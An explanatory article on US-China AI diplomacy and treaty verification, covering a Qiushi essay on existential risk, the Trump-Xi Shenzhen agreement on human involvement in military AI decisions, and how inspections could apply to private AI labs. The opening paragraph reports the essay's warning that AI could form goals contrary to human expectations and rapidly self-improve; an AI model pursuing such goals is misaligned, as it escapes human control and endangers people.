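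On 16 November, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, points out that the essay does not call for a slowdown and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The essay is stronger evidence that Chinese officials may now discuss the danger openly than that Beijing has changed its policy.

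Three days later the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then described the agreement as covering "major" operations (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). A promise about major operations would leave out a single drone that chooses its own target. The new promise is broader than the one Xi and President Biden made in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military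 AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained by 28 November how the new promise would work.

The dispute over chips continues, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The wider international institutions for AI mostly study and advise. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can inspect a laboratory. The G7, a group of rich democracies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and companies can report on their compliance through the OECD, an economic organisation. These bodies could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, which a treaty would have to define.

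### What private ownership changes

A treaty would bind AI companies only through domestic law, which can take years to enact and carry out. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court confirmed that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until October 1998, and routine inspections of private American chemical plants began only in 2000. With a similar delay for AI, companies could release several generations of models before the treaty's rules applied to them.

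That convention's inspectors also have no power over AI companies. In March 2026 they published a report on how AI could make harmful chemicals easier to design. But as Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes* points out, they cannot make a company in San Francisco hand over its test results. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* adds that frontier laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules.

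The US government might also be unable to make an accurate declaration to China, because no federal statute requires an American company to report every large training run. The new alert channel has the same weakness, because the government could not have warned China about the attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI, by its own account, was unaware of it. China's government can more easily order a company to report, but a local laboratory might still hide bad news.

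Companies would also fear for their trade secrets, as the owners of centrifuge plants did. In the early 1980s, governments, plant operators and the IAEA worked out how to inspect those plants while protecting their designs. Inspectors may ask to enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, and the operator must let them in within two hours. That is enough time to hide sensitive equipment but not to rebuild the plant to make bomb material. Inspectors at AI companies could similarly check a chip's fingerprints on computers that stay on site, so that the weights don't leave.

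Ferguson wants the companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. Such an agreement could break antitrust law and would not cover Chinese developers. A law that required companies to report large training runs and serious incidents would be more useful to a negotiator. Congress could pass it before any treaty existed, and the government could then decide which of the reported information to share with China.
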